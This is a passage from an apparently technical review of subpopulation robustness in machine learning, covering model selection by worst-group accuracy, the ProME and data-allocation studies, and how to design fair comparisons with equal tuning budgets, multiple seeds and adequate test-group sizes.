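Model selection can also improve without a new objective. A model that looked poor can become the best candidate once its last layer is refitted on balanced data. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves many versions of a network during training, refits the last layer of each, and only then chooses by worst-group accuracy. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. The three-point gain doesn't measure the effect of selection alone, because the baselines are published figures from other experimental set-ups and *ProME* also changes how the network learns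 its features.

### Designing a fair test

A test should report the ordinary average on the natural mix of cases alongside the worst-group result, so that users can see how much average performance is lost to improve the worst group. It should also report the CVaR of a continuous loss such as log-loss, because, as shown earlier, the CVaR of an error rate ranks models in the same order as the error rate itself.

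A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tuning trials, the same validation data and the same rule for choosing the final model. Even then, equal trials slightly favour methods with fewer settings to tune. Idrissi and colleagues tuned four settings for ERM and six for Just Train Twice, so 50 trials covered less of the search space for Just Train Twice.

Comparing a worst-case objective with training on balanced groups shows whether the objective adds anything beyond the balancing. Balancing the classes is also worth testing because it needs no group labels in training, and it averaged 76.2% in the 2021 study, above Just Train Twice. Exactly equal groups may not be necessary. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a linear classifier would perform after training on different mixes of four groups, assuming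 normally distributed features. Equal shares gave an average group accuracy of 92.1%. Of the 117,649 mixes tested, a tenth scored above 91.8%, including some that were far from equal. The calculation uses the best classifier for each mix, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning from 56 examples.

Several seeds are essential because worst-group accuracy varies between runs. Over five runs on CelebA, its standard deviation was 3.7 points for ERM and 7.7 for Just Train Twice. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 3 points, each needs about 18 runs for a 2-point difference between their averages to equal two standard errors.

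Running more seeds does not make up for a tiny test group, because every run uses the same test examples. On NICO++, another dataset To and colleagues used, worst-group accuracy was 33.3% for the longer-trained ERM and 50.0% for the prototypes, with no variation between seeds for either. Accuracies of one third and one half suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images. Even with 100 test cases, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.
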